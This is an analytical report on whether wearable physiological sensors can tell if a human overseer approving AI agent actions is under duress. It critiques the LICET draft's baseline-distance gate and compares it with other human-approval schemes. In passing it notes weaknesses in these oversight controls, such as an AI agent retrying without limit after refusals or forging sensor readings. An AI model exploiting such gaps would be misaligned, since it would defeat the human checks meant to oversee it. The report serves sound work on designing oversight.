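# Can physiological signals reliably tell whether a human overseer is under duress?

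## What duress is and what a sensor would have to measure

Some AI systems have to wait for a person's approval before they take certain actions, such as moving a large sum of money or changing a live computer network. The person is the overseer, and the point at which the action waits is an approval gate. The gate protects people only while the overseer is free to say no. A coercer who frightens the overseer into saying yes gets the action approved. Some proposals, including the draft called LICET, would therefore have the gate also check the overseer's body for signs of alarm and refuse an approval that comes with them. Such a bodily-signal gate would use sensors of heart rate, sweat, breathing, skin temperature or tremor. Whether it could work depends on what duress is, what those sensors record, and how reliably duress produces those readings.

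### The parts of duress

A person is under duress when, because of a threat, they do something they would otherwise refuse to do. Philosophers mostly discuss this as coercion. Robert Nozick gave the most influential account in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets it out as six conditions. Applied to an overseer, the conditions are that (1) the coercer wants her to approve something, (2) he makes a claim to her, (3) the claim is that refusing will bring a consequence that makes refusal less attractive than approval, (4) she finds the claim credible, (5) she approves, and (6) part of her reason is to make the consequence less likely.

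The listed conditions concern what the overseer believes and why she acts, and they include neither fear nor any bodily state. Joel Feinberg's rival account explains coercion partly by the psychological pressure that the victim experiences, but it does not tie that pressure to a bodily sign either.

The third part, the reason for the act, is easy to overlook. Kiener's *Coercion* describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake and hands over the money out of pity. On the usual view, the robber did not coerce him, because the threat was not why he paid. An overseer at a gate could also be threatened when she would have approved anyway. She may tremble while giving an approval that is her own.

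The philosopher Alan Wertheimer counts a threat as coercive only if it leaves the victim no reasonable choice but to give in, so a threatened beating might excuse signing a contract but not committing murder. Theorists disagree about whether the threat must also be wrongful. On what Kiener calls moralised views, an employer who threatens to fire someone for refusing sex coerces them, but one who threatens to fire them for refusing ordinary work does not. Non-moralised views also count lawful threats as coercion, such as a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot". An overseer could feel the same dread at a manager's legitimate warning as at an extortionist's threat, and her pulse would not show which she had heard.

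Criminal law treats conduct under duress as a choice. The commentary on Hawaii's duress statute, the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS 0702 0231*, explains that the defendant's conduct still results from "conscious determination"; the law excuses it because most people would have done the same. Duress therefore differs from fatigue and from impairment by drink, drugs or illness, which weaken the capacity to judge. A coerced overseer may fully understand the action and choose it as the lesser harm.

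The other related conditions differ from duress in their causes. Stress is a response to demands of any kind, including a heavy workload. Fear is an emotion that a storm or a medical result can produce without any coercion. Undue influence works through trust or dependence, as when a mentor pressures a junior colleague, and needs no threat. A deceived overseer acts willingly on false beliefs. Several of these conditions would make an approval worthless, so a designer might reasonably want to detect them too, but detecting them does not make a device a duress detector.

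### What the signals record

The signals all depend at least partly on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, sweat glands and blood vessels involuntarily. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort, and its parasympathetic branch slows the heart at rest. Autonomic arousal is activation of this system, and it is the only thing a gate based on bodily signals could observe directly.

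Heart rate is the net result of sympathetic and parasympathetic activity. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for a typical 40-year-old. Without nervous input, the heart would beat every 600 milliseconds (ms), or 100 times a minute. Sympathetic activity shortens that interval by 35 ms and parasympathetic activity lengthens it by 280 ms, which gives 845 ms, or 71 beats a minute. A faster heart can therefore mean more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity or some change in both, as happens when a person stands up, and an observer can't tell which from heart rate alone.

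Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. A common measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between each interval and the next. Intervals of 800, 840 and 810 ms differ by 40 and 30 ms, so the RMSSD is the square root of 1,250, or about 35 ms. RMSSD mostly reflects the activity of the parasympathetic branch of the nervous system, which can act from one beat to the next, and it tends to fall under strain. But *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context* (Ghazzal, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) warns that identical values can arise from quite different states. *Heart rate variability measurement and influencing factors* (Damoun, Amekran and colleagues, 2024) lists age, alcohol, drugs, room temperature, noise and time of day among the factors that affect heart rate variability.

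A belt around the chest can record breathing, which follows rhythms generated by the brainstem but can also be changed at will. Breathing complicates the heart measures because slower or deeper breaths increase the part of heart rate variability that rises and falls with each breath. Quintana and Heathers (2014), in *Considerations in the assessment of heart rate variability in biobehavioral research*, ask whether some of the heart changes in emotion experiments actually reflect changes in breathing. Speech also disturbs the measurement, and Quigley and colleagues include the silent speech that accompanies hard mental work, presumably including an overseer's reading of a difficult request.

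Electrodermal activity is the change in how well the skin conducts electricity. A sensor applies a small constant voltage between two electrodes, and the current rises when sympathetic nerves make the sweat ducts fill with salty fluid, according to *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection*. The signal has a slow level, which drifts over minutes to hours, and quick peaks that appear one to five seconds after a stimulus. Of the six signals, this one has the clearest link to the sympathetic branch. *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables* lists emotion, mental effort, attention and stress as triggers of sympathetic activity, and concludes that the measure is sensitive but lacks specificity. Engineers who study heating and cooling use the same signal, sometimes from the same wristbands, to tell when people are getting too warm, according to *Wearable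 Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*.

Skin temperature falls when sympathetic nerves narrow the small vessels of the fingers or face. *Psychophysiology of positive and negative emotions* reports that fingertips cool with stress and warm with joy, and that hand shape and room temperature also affect fingertip temperature. In people who are already cold, mental stress can widen the vessels instead. *Cold-induced vasodilation* attributes this to the vessels being already fully narrowed.

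Everyone's hands also tremble slightly, at about 8 to 12 cycles a second. Anxiety makes the tremor larger. So do exercise, fatigue, too much caffeine and an overactive thyroid, as *Tremor Syndromes* notes.

### From threat to refusal

For a bodily-signal gate to stop a coerced approval, six things have to happen in order, and each can fail.

1. Someone threatens the overseer. If the coercer uses a bribe, a lie or a position of trust instead, there is no duress to find.
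2. The overseer appraises the threat as a present danger while she is approving. She may instead have accepted it long ago, or feel that approving is what makes her family safe, in which case the moment of approval could bring relief.
3. The appraisal arouses her body. People differ widely here. Quigley and colleagues describe substantial variation between individuals in how the two branches respond to the same stimulus, and drugs or training may blunt the response further.
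4. The sensor reads the arousal. Movement degrades the optical pulse sensors in wristbands, and a single missed heartbeat in a two-minute recording can inflate heart rate variability several times over, which would make a frightened person look calm.
5. Software classifies the reading as duress. It usually does so by comparison with a baseline, the person's own resting values. A baseline that dates from after the threats began already contains them.
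6. The gate refuses, and the refusal helps. A coercer who is standing in the room can order another attempt, or punish the overseer for the failed one.

The fourth link is less secure than the popularity of wearables might suggest. In *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026) put two skin-conductance devices on the same wrist, with their electrodes about a centimetre apart. The 53 volunteers did breathing exercises, a rapid colour-naming task and a walk along a virtual plank 80 storeys up. The researchers excluded 12 volunteers because one device or the other gave an unusable signal. Among the remaining 41, the mean correlation between the two signals was 0.30, and only 5 per cent of the differences in the number of peaks per minute fell within limits set in advance. Both devices detected a response to the plank walk on all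 four measures, but the newer wristband registered a rise on only two during the milder colour-naming task. A wristband can therefore probably detect strong fright in a quiet laboratory, but a gate would need it to do much more. A gate would also need a rule for unusable signals. Refusing to proceed would block honest work, while allowing the action would let a coercer exploit a loose strap.

Because the links come one after another, their failures compound. If the threat has occurred and each of the five later links holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the gate would stop about 59 per cent of coerced approvals.

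All of that concerns how threat causes arousal. The gate has to infer threat from arousal, which is difficult because many other things also arouse people. *Developing Coercion Detection Solutions for Biometric Security* (Matthew and Anderson, 2016) proposes adding coercion detection to fingerprint readers and similar locks. It treats deviation from a preset level as the sign of coercion, but also calls stress a questionable indicator because stress is so common at work. Lie detection has long had the same problem. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), a review of the evidence written for the US government, found that the states that accompany lying, such as fear of being judged a liar, also arise in people telling the truth, and that anxiety about the test itself affects the readings.

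### Four overseers

An overseer who gives an approval with an armed intruder behind her chair is under duress by any definition, and she is very likely afraid when she gives it. Designers build for this case. Even here, the sensors would record her fear but not the intruder's demand, and an intruder who wanted only her wallet might produce the same readings.

A second overseer learned weeks ago that someone would harm his family unless he approved a certain request. He has stopped looking for a way out, and when the request arrives, he approves it. He is as coerced as the woman with the intruder, since he acts because of the threat and would otherwise refuse, but the definition doesn't require his heart to race.

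A real case resembles the second overseer's. In the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Toscano* (1977), a chiropractor said that a man had telephoned on a Friday evening and threatened him and his wife. He completed a false medical report on the Saturday and delivered it on the Sunday, and he said the man was not present either time. The trial judge had refused to let the jury consider duress because the danger was not immediate. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, ordered a new trial and held that duress need not rest on a threat of immediate injury. New York's statute, published by the State Senate as *Duress*, still requires a threat of imminent force. The two states disagree over whom to excuse, but a gate needs to stop the approval whether or not a court would later excuse it. The chiropractor said he was still frightened enough afterwards to move house, so the case shows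 that duress can outlast the coercer's presence by days, but not how often people become as calm as the second overseer.

No one is coercing the third overseer. An AI system has asked her to approve shutting down part of a regional power grid to prevent a larger failure, and she can see that either answer may hurt people. Her skin conductance rises with attention and effort as well as with alarm. Her nose may also cool, since heavy mental workload narrows facial blood vessels much as stress does, according to the *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*. A gate that requires calm would block her because she understood the stakes, while a colleague who approved the same shutdown without reading the request might pass. Such false alarms would be most common on the gravest decisions, so a rate measured on routine approvals would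 understate the rate for those decisions.

The fourth overseer is calm because somebody has lied to him. He approves a request described as a routine backup that actually deletes the records. He faces no threat, so he is not under duress, and a perfect duress detector would correctly find none. His approval is still worthless because he didn't know what he was approving, and a calm reading can't show that an overseer understood the action.

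### Counting a test's errors

Judging how often a gate would go wrong takes four measures, which the table illustrates with invented counts for 1,000 approvals.

| | Under duress | Not under duress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate refuses | 80 | 144 | 224 |
| Gate allows | 20 | 756 | 776 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 756 of 900, or 84 per cent. The base rate is the share of tested occasions on which the condition is present, here 100 of 1,000, or 10 per cent. Real duress is surely much rarer than that, and as the base rate falls, a larger share of refusals are false alarms.

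Sensitivity and specificity depend on where the designer sets the threshold. A gate that refuses at the slightest arousal catches more duress but also blocks more honest approvals. The accuracy index summarises the test across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a random case of duress scores higher than a random approval without duress, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The percentages behind the table come from a worked example by the National Research Council, which assumed a polygraph with an index of 0.90. At one threshold, that test would catch 80 per cent of spies and falsely flag 16 per cent of everyone else. At a higher threshold, it would falsely flag only 0.4 per cent but catch only 20 per cent of the spies.

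An index also applies only to the two groups that the researchers compared. A device might almost perfectly distinguish the woman with the intruder from people resting in a quiet room, but do little better than chance at distinguishing her from the woman deciding about the power grid.

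## Proposals to tie approval of AI actions to the overseer's body

*LICET* (Pereira, 2026), a draft whose title is Latin for "it is permitted", sets out exact rules for a bodily-signal gate, so readers can calculate how often the gate would refuse a calm overseer. The gate is meant for AI systems that change medicine doses, wire money or adjust a power grid once a person has agreed. Passwords, passkeys and digital signatures establish who agreed. Pereira wants the gate to establish also that the person was free and mentally competent at that moment, and calls the lack of such a check the "intent gap".

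Pereira, who works for the Brazilian company eColabs, wrote LICET as an Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The July 2026 version is an "Individual Submission", which means it is Pereira's own proposal and the IETF has not endorsed it. It expires on 3 January 2027 unless Pereira renews it, and under the standard notice on the front, it should be cited only as "work in progress".

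### The checks in order

An AI agent sends LICET's server a description of the proposed action, its own identifier, the target and the time. The server then has a wearable device record the overseer's physiological signals for at least 60 seconds, applies the checks below, and blocks the action if any check fails.

| Check | What the overseer needs to pass | Code if she fails |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram | A similarity of at least 0.85 to her enrolled heart trace | IDENTITY_MISMATCH |
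| Skin conductance | A level above a personal floor | LIVENESS_FAILED |
| Drug patterns | No match with any of three patterns | PHARMACOLOGICAL_ANOMALY |
| Distance from calm | A distance of at most 2.5 | STATE_ANOMALY |
| Blood oxygen | A saturation of at least 90 per cent | COGNITIVE_IMPAIRMENT |

The electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, identifies the overseer. The shape of the waves depends mainly on the anatomy of her heart, so she would still match under coercion, and a match does not indicate whether she is afraid.

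Pereira uses skin conductance to confirm that a living body is wearing the sensor, but recommends no minimum value. Alarm raises skin conductance, so a frightened overseer would meet any minimum more easily than a relaxed one. If the device has no skin conductance sensor, the server logs the missing reading and continues, which would happen often because most consumer wearables lack one. Pereira names the Apple Watch for the electrocardiogram, and the WHOOP 5 and Samsung Galaxy Watch 7 for skin conductance.

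The drug rules cover cases where a coercer medicates the overseer to make her look calm. They use standard deviations, which measure how much her readings usually vary around their mean.

- For beta-blockers, which blunt the effects of adrenaline, the rule looks for tremor more than 2 standard deviations below baseline and a heart rate more than 15 per cent above it.
- For anticholinergics such as atropine, which reduce sweating, it looks for skin conductance more than 1.5 standard deviations below baseline, RMSSD more than 1 above, and warmer skin.
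- For opioids such as fentanyl, it looks for breathing more than 2 standard deviations slower than baseline, warmer skin, and RMSSD below baseline.

Each of the drug rules needs data on tremor, skin temperature or breathing, which Pereira recommends recording but does not require. A gate that met only the minimum requirements could not apply any of these rules.

The beta-blocker rule also looks too narrow, because it applies only when the heart has sped up, and these drugs slow the heart. The typical 40-year-old from the previous section has a heart rate of 71 beats a minute, which would have to rise to about 82 for the rule to apply. If the drug fully blocked the sympathetic effect on the heart, the heart would reach 82 only if it lost about half of its parasympathetic slowing. The rule would not apply to an overseer whose heart stayed below that rate, although her unusually steady hands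 would still add to her distance from calm.

Only the blood-oxygen check concerns mental competence, and it is a weak test because people who are drunk, exhausted or deceived usually have normal blood oxygen.

None of the refusal codes mentions coercion. The server's reply to the AI agent does include a "coercion risk" of low, medium or high, but the July version has no rule for calculating it. Pereira's first version, from three days earlier, rated the risk high if the heart rate was above 130 beats a minute and RMSSD was under 20 milliseconds, medium if the heart rate was above 100 and RMSSD was under 35, and low otherwise. A threat that drove an overseer's pulse from 71 to 95 would therefore have counted as low risk. Pereira acknowledged that fixed cut-offs could wrongly flag people with naturally fast hearts and miss highly trained people, and the July version compares each overseer with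 her own baseline instead.

### Distance from a calm baseline

To make a baseline, the overseer sits for at least five sessions of at least three minutes each, spread over three or more days. She must be calm and resting, with no exercise in the previous half hour and no stimulants in the previous two hours. The baseline expires after 30 days, so the effects of a longer-lasting threat can be recorded in the next one. Pereira warns that the baseline relies on the overseer's own account.

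At each approval, the server looks at five signals: RMSSD, the level of skin conductance, the rate of its quick peaks, skin temperature, and tremor. Heart rate is not among them. The server first converts each signal to a z-score:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Here x_i is the new reading of signal i, μ_i is the overseer's baseline mean for that signal, and σ_i is its baseline standard deviation. A z-score of +1 means one standard deviation above her usual value. The server then combines the five scores into a single number, the Mahalanobis distance:

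D = √((z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m))

In this formula, z is the column of five z-scores and m is the column of their means when the overseer is calm. These means are all zero if they come from the same baseline readings used to standardize the scores. S is the covariance matrix, a five-by-five table of how the calm scores vary together, and S⁻¹ is its inverse. The superscript T turns the column into a row, so the multiplication yields one number. Pereira recommends refusing any approval with a D greater than 2.5.

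If the five signals vary independently, D is the square root of the sum of the squared z-scores. An overseer who is 1.1 standard deviations from her mean on all five signals has a D of 2.46 and passes, but at 1.2 standard deviations her D is 2.68 and she fails.

The matrix matters when signals usually move together. Suppose the level of skin conductance and the rate of peaks have a correlation of 0.8. If both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is only 1.05, because they often rise together. If one is one standard deviation above average and the other is one below, the distance is 3.16.

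D measures how unusual a reading is for a calm overseer. The formula includes no information about how coercion affects the body. It also ignores direction, because reversing the sign of every z-score leaves D unchanged. An overseer who is unusually relaxed, with dry skin, warm fingers and steady hands, therefore gets the same D as one who is alarmed to the same degree. Ignoring direction makes some sense as a defence against sedatives, but it means the gate would also refuse people for being too calm.

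### How often calm overseers would fail

Pereira gives no false-alarm rate, but one can be calculated from the rules. If a calm overseer's five readings follow a joint normal distribution, and her baseline is exactly right, D² follows a chi-square distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The limit of 2.5 corresponds to a D² of 6.25, and about 28 per cent of the distribution lies above that, so the gate would refuse that share of approvals from calm, uncoerced people. An overseer who approved 20 requests on an ordinary day would be refused five or six times.

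A calm overseer is much more likely to exceed a limit of 2.5 when five signals are measured than when one is. For a single signal, only about 1 calm reading in 80 would lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. With five signals, the deviations add up. The average D² of a calm overseer is then 5, which corresponds to a distance of 2.24, already close to the limit.

A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but miss more frightened people. The next table compares Pereira's limit with one chosen to refuse only 1 per cent of calm readings. It assumes that the signals are independent and that a threat shifts all of them by the same number of standard deviations without changing their spread. The sizes of the shifts are invented, since nobody has measured them for coerced overseers.

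| Limit on D | Calm overseer refused | Refused if threat shifts each signal by 1 | Refused if threat shifts each signal by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 28% | 73% | over 99% |
| 3.88 | 1% | 17% | 86% |

The formula could therefore work quite well if coercion always produced a large change in all five signals. If the change is moderate, no limit gives both few false alarms and few misses. A designer can choose the limit, but experiments must establish how strongly and consistently threats affect the body.

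The calculation also favors LICET because it assumes a perfect baseline. Pereira describes S as the covariance of z-scores "across sessions", which suggests one value per signal from each session. The minimum baseline of five sessions would then give five points. Subtracting their mean leaves at most four independent directions of variation, so S has rank 4 at most. S is a five-by-five matrix and needs rank 5 to have the inverse that D requires. A deployment that collected the minimum baseline in this way could not compute D.

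A sixth session would usually make the matrix invertible, but the estimate would be very poor. With normally distributed readings and one value per session, a limit of 2.5 would refuse about 92 per cent of calm approvals after six sessions, 69 per cent after ten and 55 per cent after fifteen. The rate approaches 28 per cent only with a very long baseline. A developer could get more points by cutting each session into one-minute pieces, but pieces of the same session resemble each other, so they add less information than separate sessions do. Standard methods exist for stabilising such a matrix, but the draft specifies none of them.

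The gate would probably perform worse in real approvals than these figures suggest, because the baseline comes from people sitting at rest and an overseer reading a serious request is not. Her baseline sessions also last three minutes, while the gate may use only one, and averages over shorter periods vary more.

### "Coercion-free", but not with certainty

Pereira compares LICET with passwords, fixed biometrics such as fingerprints, passkeys and digital signatures in a table with columns for identity, liveness, "Coercion-free", "Cognitively intact" and "Drug-resistant". LICET gets a yes in every column, and the other methods get a no in the last three. Pereira is much more cautious in the notes on the distance check, writing that it "does not claim to detect coercion with certainty" and is meant to make attacks that use drugs harder. The draft gives no other justification for the yes under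 "Coercion-free".

Measuring five signals plausibly makes coercion with drugs harder, because the coercer would have to keep all five near the overseer's usual values at once instead of only slowing her pulse. Pereira's stronger claim, that the five signals are independent and each additional one makes the attack exponentially harder, is less plausible. Two of the five come from the same sweat glands, so a drug that stops sweating would change both. If the overseer has had weeks to get used to the threat, the coercer needs no drugs, and the extra signals don't make his attack any harder.

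The July draft reports no tests on coerced people and gives no sensitivity or specificity for anyone. Its references include a 1982 study of beta-blockers and stage fright, and WESAD, a public set of wearable-sensor recordings made during laboratory stress, but nobody was coerced in either.

Pereira is more careful about whether the readings are genuine, and defines four trust levels for the sensors. At L0, software simulates the readings. At L1, a phone's operating system authenticates them, and at L2, a key built into the hardware authenticates them. At L3, a protected chip would certify the sensor's measurement, but no consumer device offers this yet. Systems that rely on LICET must not treat L0 or L1 readings as proof of a real measurement.

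These levels protect against forged data, which is a danger if the AI agent or a coercer can access the overseer's phone, but they do not make a reading accurate. Two genuine devices on the same wrist can disagree, as the wristband comparison in the previous section showed. Pereira considers optical wrist sensors good enough for heart rate and blood oxygen, but neither is one of the five signals in D.

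LICET also keeps records for auditors. For each approval, the server computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the action, the agent, the target and the time, and combines it with three bodily readings to make a signature. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a way to show that one knows a secret number without revealing it. The proof is meant to let an outsider confirm that a valid signature existed without seeing anyone's heart rate.

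As specified, the proof still requires an auditor to trust the server. The server derives the secret number from the signature, but the two equations the auditor checks would also hold for a number chosen at random. Even a sound version would show only that the server had signed some readings, not that the overseer was free of duress.

The procedure after a failed check is also underspecified. The AI agent receives the reason for the refusal, and the draft sets no limit on how soon or how often it can ask again. If the overseer's resting heart rate differs from baseline by more than 15 per cent, the system should require "manual confirmation" before it accepts the approval. Pereira does not specify who confirms. If it is the overseer, a coercer can order her to confirm too.

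### Proving presence and proving freedom

Other proposals for approving AI actions also use biometrics but claim less. Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that biometric checks should establish that a human is present and link that person's deliberate approval to specific actions. A coerced approval can fully meet this standard because people under duress still choose what they do.

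*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) describes BIND, a system that ties an AI agent's authority to a person's face.

1. The system encrypts the agent's identifier and the limits of its task, and adds redundant bits so that it can later repair errors.
2. It photographs the overseer, turns her face into a string of bits, and mixes the two strings with an exclusive-or operation, which flips a bit of one wherever the other has a 1.
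3. The agent carries the mixed string as its token. When it wants to act, an auditor mixes the token with the overseer's stored face data, which cancels out most of the face.
4. Two photographs of the same person differ slightly, so some bits come out wrong. If the wrong bits are no more than roughly 14 or 15 per cent, the error correction recovers the agent's identifier and limits. With a stranger's face there are too many errors, and the auditor gets nothing usable.

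In the best test, BIND accepted 96 per cent of genuine matches and no false ones. The same face-recognition model accepted 89 per cent of genuine matches on photographs with more varied poses, expressions and lighting, again with no false matches. Benjamin and colleagues designed BIND against three attacks: altering a token, faking the identity of a user or agent, and reusing a valid token for an unauthorised delegation involving a different agent or user. Coercion is not one of these attacks, and BIND would not detect it because a threatened overseer has the same face.

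BIND might make a coerced overseer's position worse. It aims to make delegation "non-repudiable", meaning that the person who authorised an agent can't later deny it. This is useful when someone lies to escape blame, but if an overseer was coerced, it would leave strong evidence that she authorised the action and no evidence of why.

The biometrics company iProov takes a similar approach with its Human Approval and Presence Specification, or HAPS. iProov (2026) published it in September as an experimental specification and invited others to scrutinise it and build their own versions. McConvey (2026), in *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, describes it as a way to bind a provider's assertion of human presence and approval to a machine-readable action. Anyone who relies on the record therefore has to trust the company that made the check. The release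 includes procedural rules, test cases and part of a working implementation, according to Gadgets Magazine's *iProov publishes HAPS framework for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026). In October, iProov launched the first approval service to follow the specification. HAPS sets out to verify presence and approval, and an overseer who approves an action because an intruder is threatening her meets both conditions.

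Another Internet-Draft, the *PSEA Token Profile*, aims to prove that a verified human approved a named action at the moment of execution, and that the action that ran was the one they signed. This could help the overseer from the previous section who thought he was approving a routine backup. If the record he signed named the deletion, he would at least have had a chance to see it, and if it named a backup, the system should not have run anything else. It would not help his colleague whose family was threatened.

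Mastercard and Pereira use "intent" in different senses. In Mastercard's Verifiable Intent scheme for purchases by AI agents, the customer completes a biometric step that creates a cryptographic link between them and the agent's purchase, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Verified intent in that scheme means that the customer authorised the payment, while for Pereira it also means that the person was free and competent. If a robber forced a customer to authorise a payment, the customer's intent would be verifiable in Mastercard's sense but not in Pereira's.

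Claims about identity are also much easier to test than claims about duress. Benjamin and colleagues could count BIND's errors because they knew whether each pair of photographs showed the same person. To measure LICET's sensitivity in the same way, a researcher would need recordings of people approving requests under real threats and of the same people approving similar requests freely. No ethics committee would allow researchers to seriously threaten volunteers' families, so they have to use milder substitutes, such as frightening films, public speaking and mock crimes, and argue that the results carry over to duress.

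## Laboratory studies of whether fear has its own bodily pattern

Psychologists study fear by recording volunteers' hearts, skin and breathing while the volunteers watch frightening films, relive bad memories or are warned of electric shocks. Most of these researchers wanted to learn about emotion, not coercion. But their main question was whether fear produces a pattern distinct enough to recognise from the body alone, and a bodily-signal gate depends on the answer. *Feelings and the body* (2009) traces the question to an 1884 article by the psychologist William James.

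A usable pattern would have to be consistent, appearing in most episodes of fear, and distinctive, seldom appearing in anger, excitement or other states. Otherwise, a gate would miss frightened overseers or refuse angry or excited ones.

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compares two theories. Under the fingerprint theory, the body's response to fear varies a little between episodes but remains recognizable as fear. Under the population theory, episodes of fear differ as much as the members of a species. Someone who runs from a dog and someone who sits still and hopes it will pass are both afraid, but running and sitting still place different demands on the heart. The average response across such episodes may match none of them, just as no actual family had 3.13 members, the average for middle-class American families in 2014.

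### Six decades of experiments, pooled

Siegel and colleagues searched for experiments published from 1950 to 2013 and kept 202 studies, with about 8,400 participants. In each study, researchers tried to induce an emotion in healthy adults and compared their readings with a baseline. They excluded experiments in which people were told to control their feelings, and tasks that researchers had labelled "stress" without a clear link to one emotion.

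For each signal, the team calculated a standardised change, d, which is the mean during the emotion minus the mean at baseline, divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.5 for heart rate means that hearts sped up by half a standard deviation on average. This gave 739 results, 111 of them for fear. Many came from the same volunteers, because one experiment often recorded several signals, so the team used a model that separates the sources of scatter:

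ES_jk = β₀ + V_k + U_jk + e_jk

ES_jk is the effect on signal j in study k, and β₀ is the average effect of the emotion. V_k is how far study k as a whole departs from that average, U_jk is the further departure of signal j within that study, and e_jk is the chance error from testing a limited number of people. The team then let the average differ by signal, gave larger studies more weight, and ran the analysis separately for each emotion and for neutral tasks.

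The table gives the pooled values of d for fear, anger and happiness. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero, so there may be no true change.

| Signal | Fear | Anger | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Heart rate variability | 0.45* | −0.18* | 0.19* |
| Breathing rate | 0.91 | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| Skin conductance, slow level | 0.19* | 0.19* | 0.35 |
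| Skin conductance, quick peaks | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.37* |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.14* | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Emotions affect the body. In their abstract, Siegel and colleagues report increases for 59.4 per cent of the measures, and in their results they report increases for 22 of the 35 best-sampled combinations of signal and emotion (63 per cent). But the signals that rise in fear mostly rise in anger and happiness too. Fear and anger differ most in heart rate variability, followed by breathing rate and diastolic blood pressure, but the confidence intervals overlap even for these measures.

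These averages would be of little help to a gate. On a rough conversion that assumes readings follow normal curves of equal width, a d of 0.49 corresponds to an accuracy index of about 0.64, meaning that a heart rate recorded during fear would exceed one recorded at rest 64 per cent of the time. For breathing rate, the index would be 0.74. The difference of 0.03 between fear and anger in heart rate gives an index of 0.51, barely above chance. A gate that compared each overseer with her own baseline would probably beat 0.64 at telling fear from rest, because people's resting heart rates differ, but it couldn't separate two emotions that move the signal by the same amount.

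Results also vary between the fear studies. Chance differences between samples would explain only about 17 per cent of the variation in heart-rate results and 5 per cent of the variation in breathing-rate results. If the true effects follow a normal curve, the published figures imply that average heart rate would stay the same or fall during fear in roughly a quarter of such experiments. Experiments on students found almost no change in heart rate or breathing during fear, while those on members of the public found clear increases. Yet the make-up of the samples explained only 4 per cent of the variance in the fear results, and procedural features, such as whether researchers used films or imagery, explained 3 per cent.

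Journals tend to publish striking results more readily, which inflates averages. Siegel and colleagues tried two corrections for this, and the results for fear differed considerably. The first, trim and fill, adds hypothetical results to balance a lopsided scatter of published ones. It added 21 results for fear and cut the average effect across all signals from 0.40 to 0.14, with an interval that includes zero. The second method models how much less likely a journal is to publish a result near zero. Even assuming severe bias, it lowered the effect only from 0.47 to 0.35. Trim and fill does not always shrink effects, since it raised the estimate for anger from 0.48 to 0.62. The published average for fear is probably too high, but these data are not enough to determine by how much.

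Emotions that overlap on every signal might still differ in their combination of signals. To check, Siegel and colleagues trained a pattern classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to label new ones. Each example was the set of average changes in one group of volunteers. They trained the program on nine-tenths of the examples, had it label the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had labelled all 241.

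The classifier labelled 76 examples correctly, or 31.5 per cent. Random guessing among the six categories would score about 17 per cent, but labelling every example "anger" would have scored 31.1 per cent, because 75 of the examples were anger. The classifier correctly labelled 4 of the 37 examples of fear. It mislabelled 11 of the others as anger and 8 as sadness.

This test was seriously limited because most experiments recorded only a few signals. More than half of the values were missing, and the team had to estimate them. Complete recordings could still reveal a pattern.

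### The case for a fingerprint

Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, reviewed 134 publications and found considerable differences between emotions once subtypes are considered. For example, she separates sadness that slows the heart from sadness that speeds it up, because the two effects would cancel out in an analysis that combined them. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, she treated a change as stable if a majority of studies found it in the same direction.

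Siegel and colleagues object that this method gives a tiny experiment as much weight as a large one. Kreibig's test also requires only a bare majority of experiments to agree, which is far too low a standard for a gate. A signal that rose in six experiments out of ten would pass, but a device built on it would often be wrong.

Stemmler's 2004 meta-analysis compared only anger and fear, and found some consistent differences, though results varied a lot. Stemmler and others suspect that the key differences are in measures few researchers record, such as the total resistance of the blood vessels. The pooled data don't rule this out, since they include eight results on vessel resistance for anger and only one for fear. But LICET does not measure vessel resistance, and the usual laboratory method requires electrodes that track the blood leaving the heart.

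It is harder to dismiss Levenson's argument that laboratory methods are too weak and that a distinct pattern would emerge in real emergencies. A threat to an overseer's family would certainly be stronger than a film clip. This explains why researchers might have missed a pattern, but a designer still wouldn't know what to look for.

Weak methods also don't explain why results fail to repeat under the same conditions. Stephens and colleagues in 2010 and Kragel and LaBar in 2013 used the same music and films, and each team's classifier could distinguish the emotions within its own experiment. But according to Siegel and colleagues, the patterns the two teams found did not match. A classifier's accuracy in one experiment therefore may not hold in another, let alone in an overseer's office.

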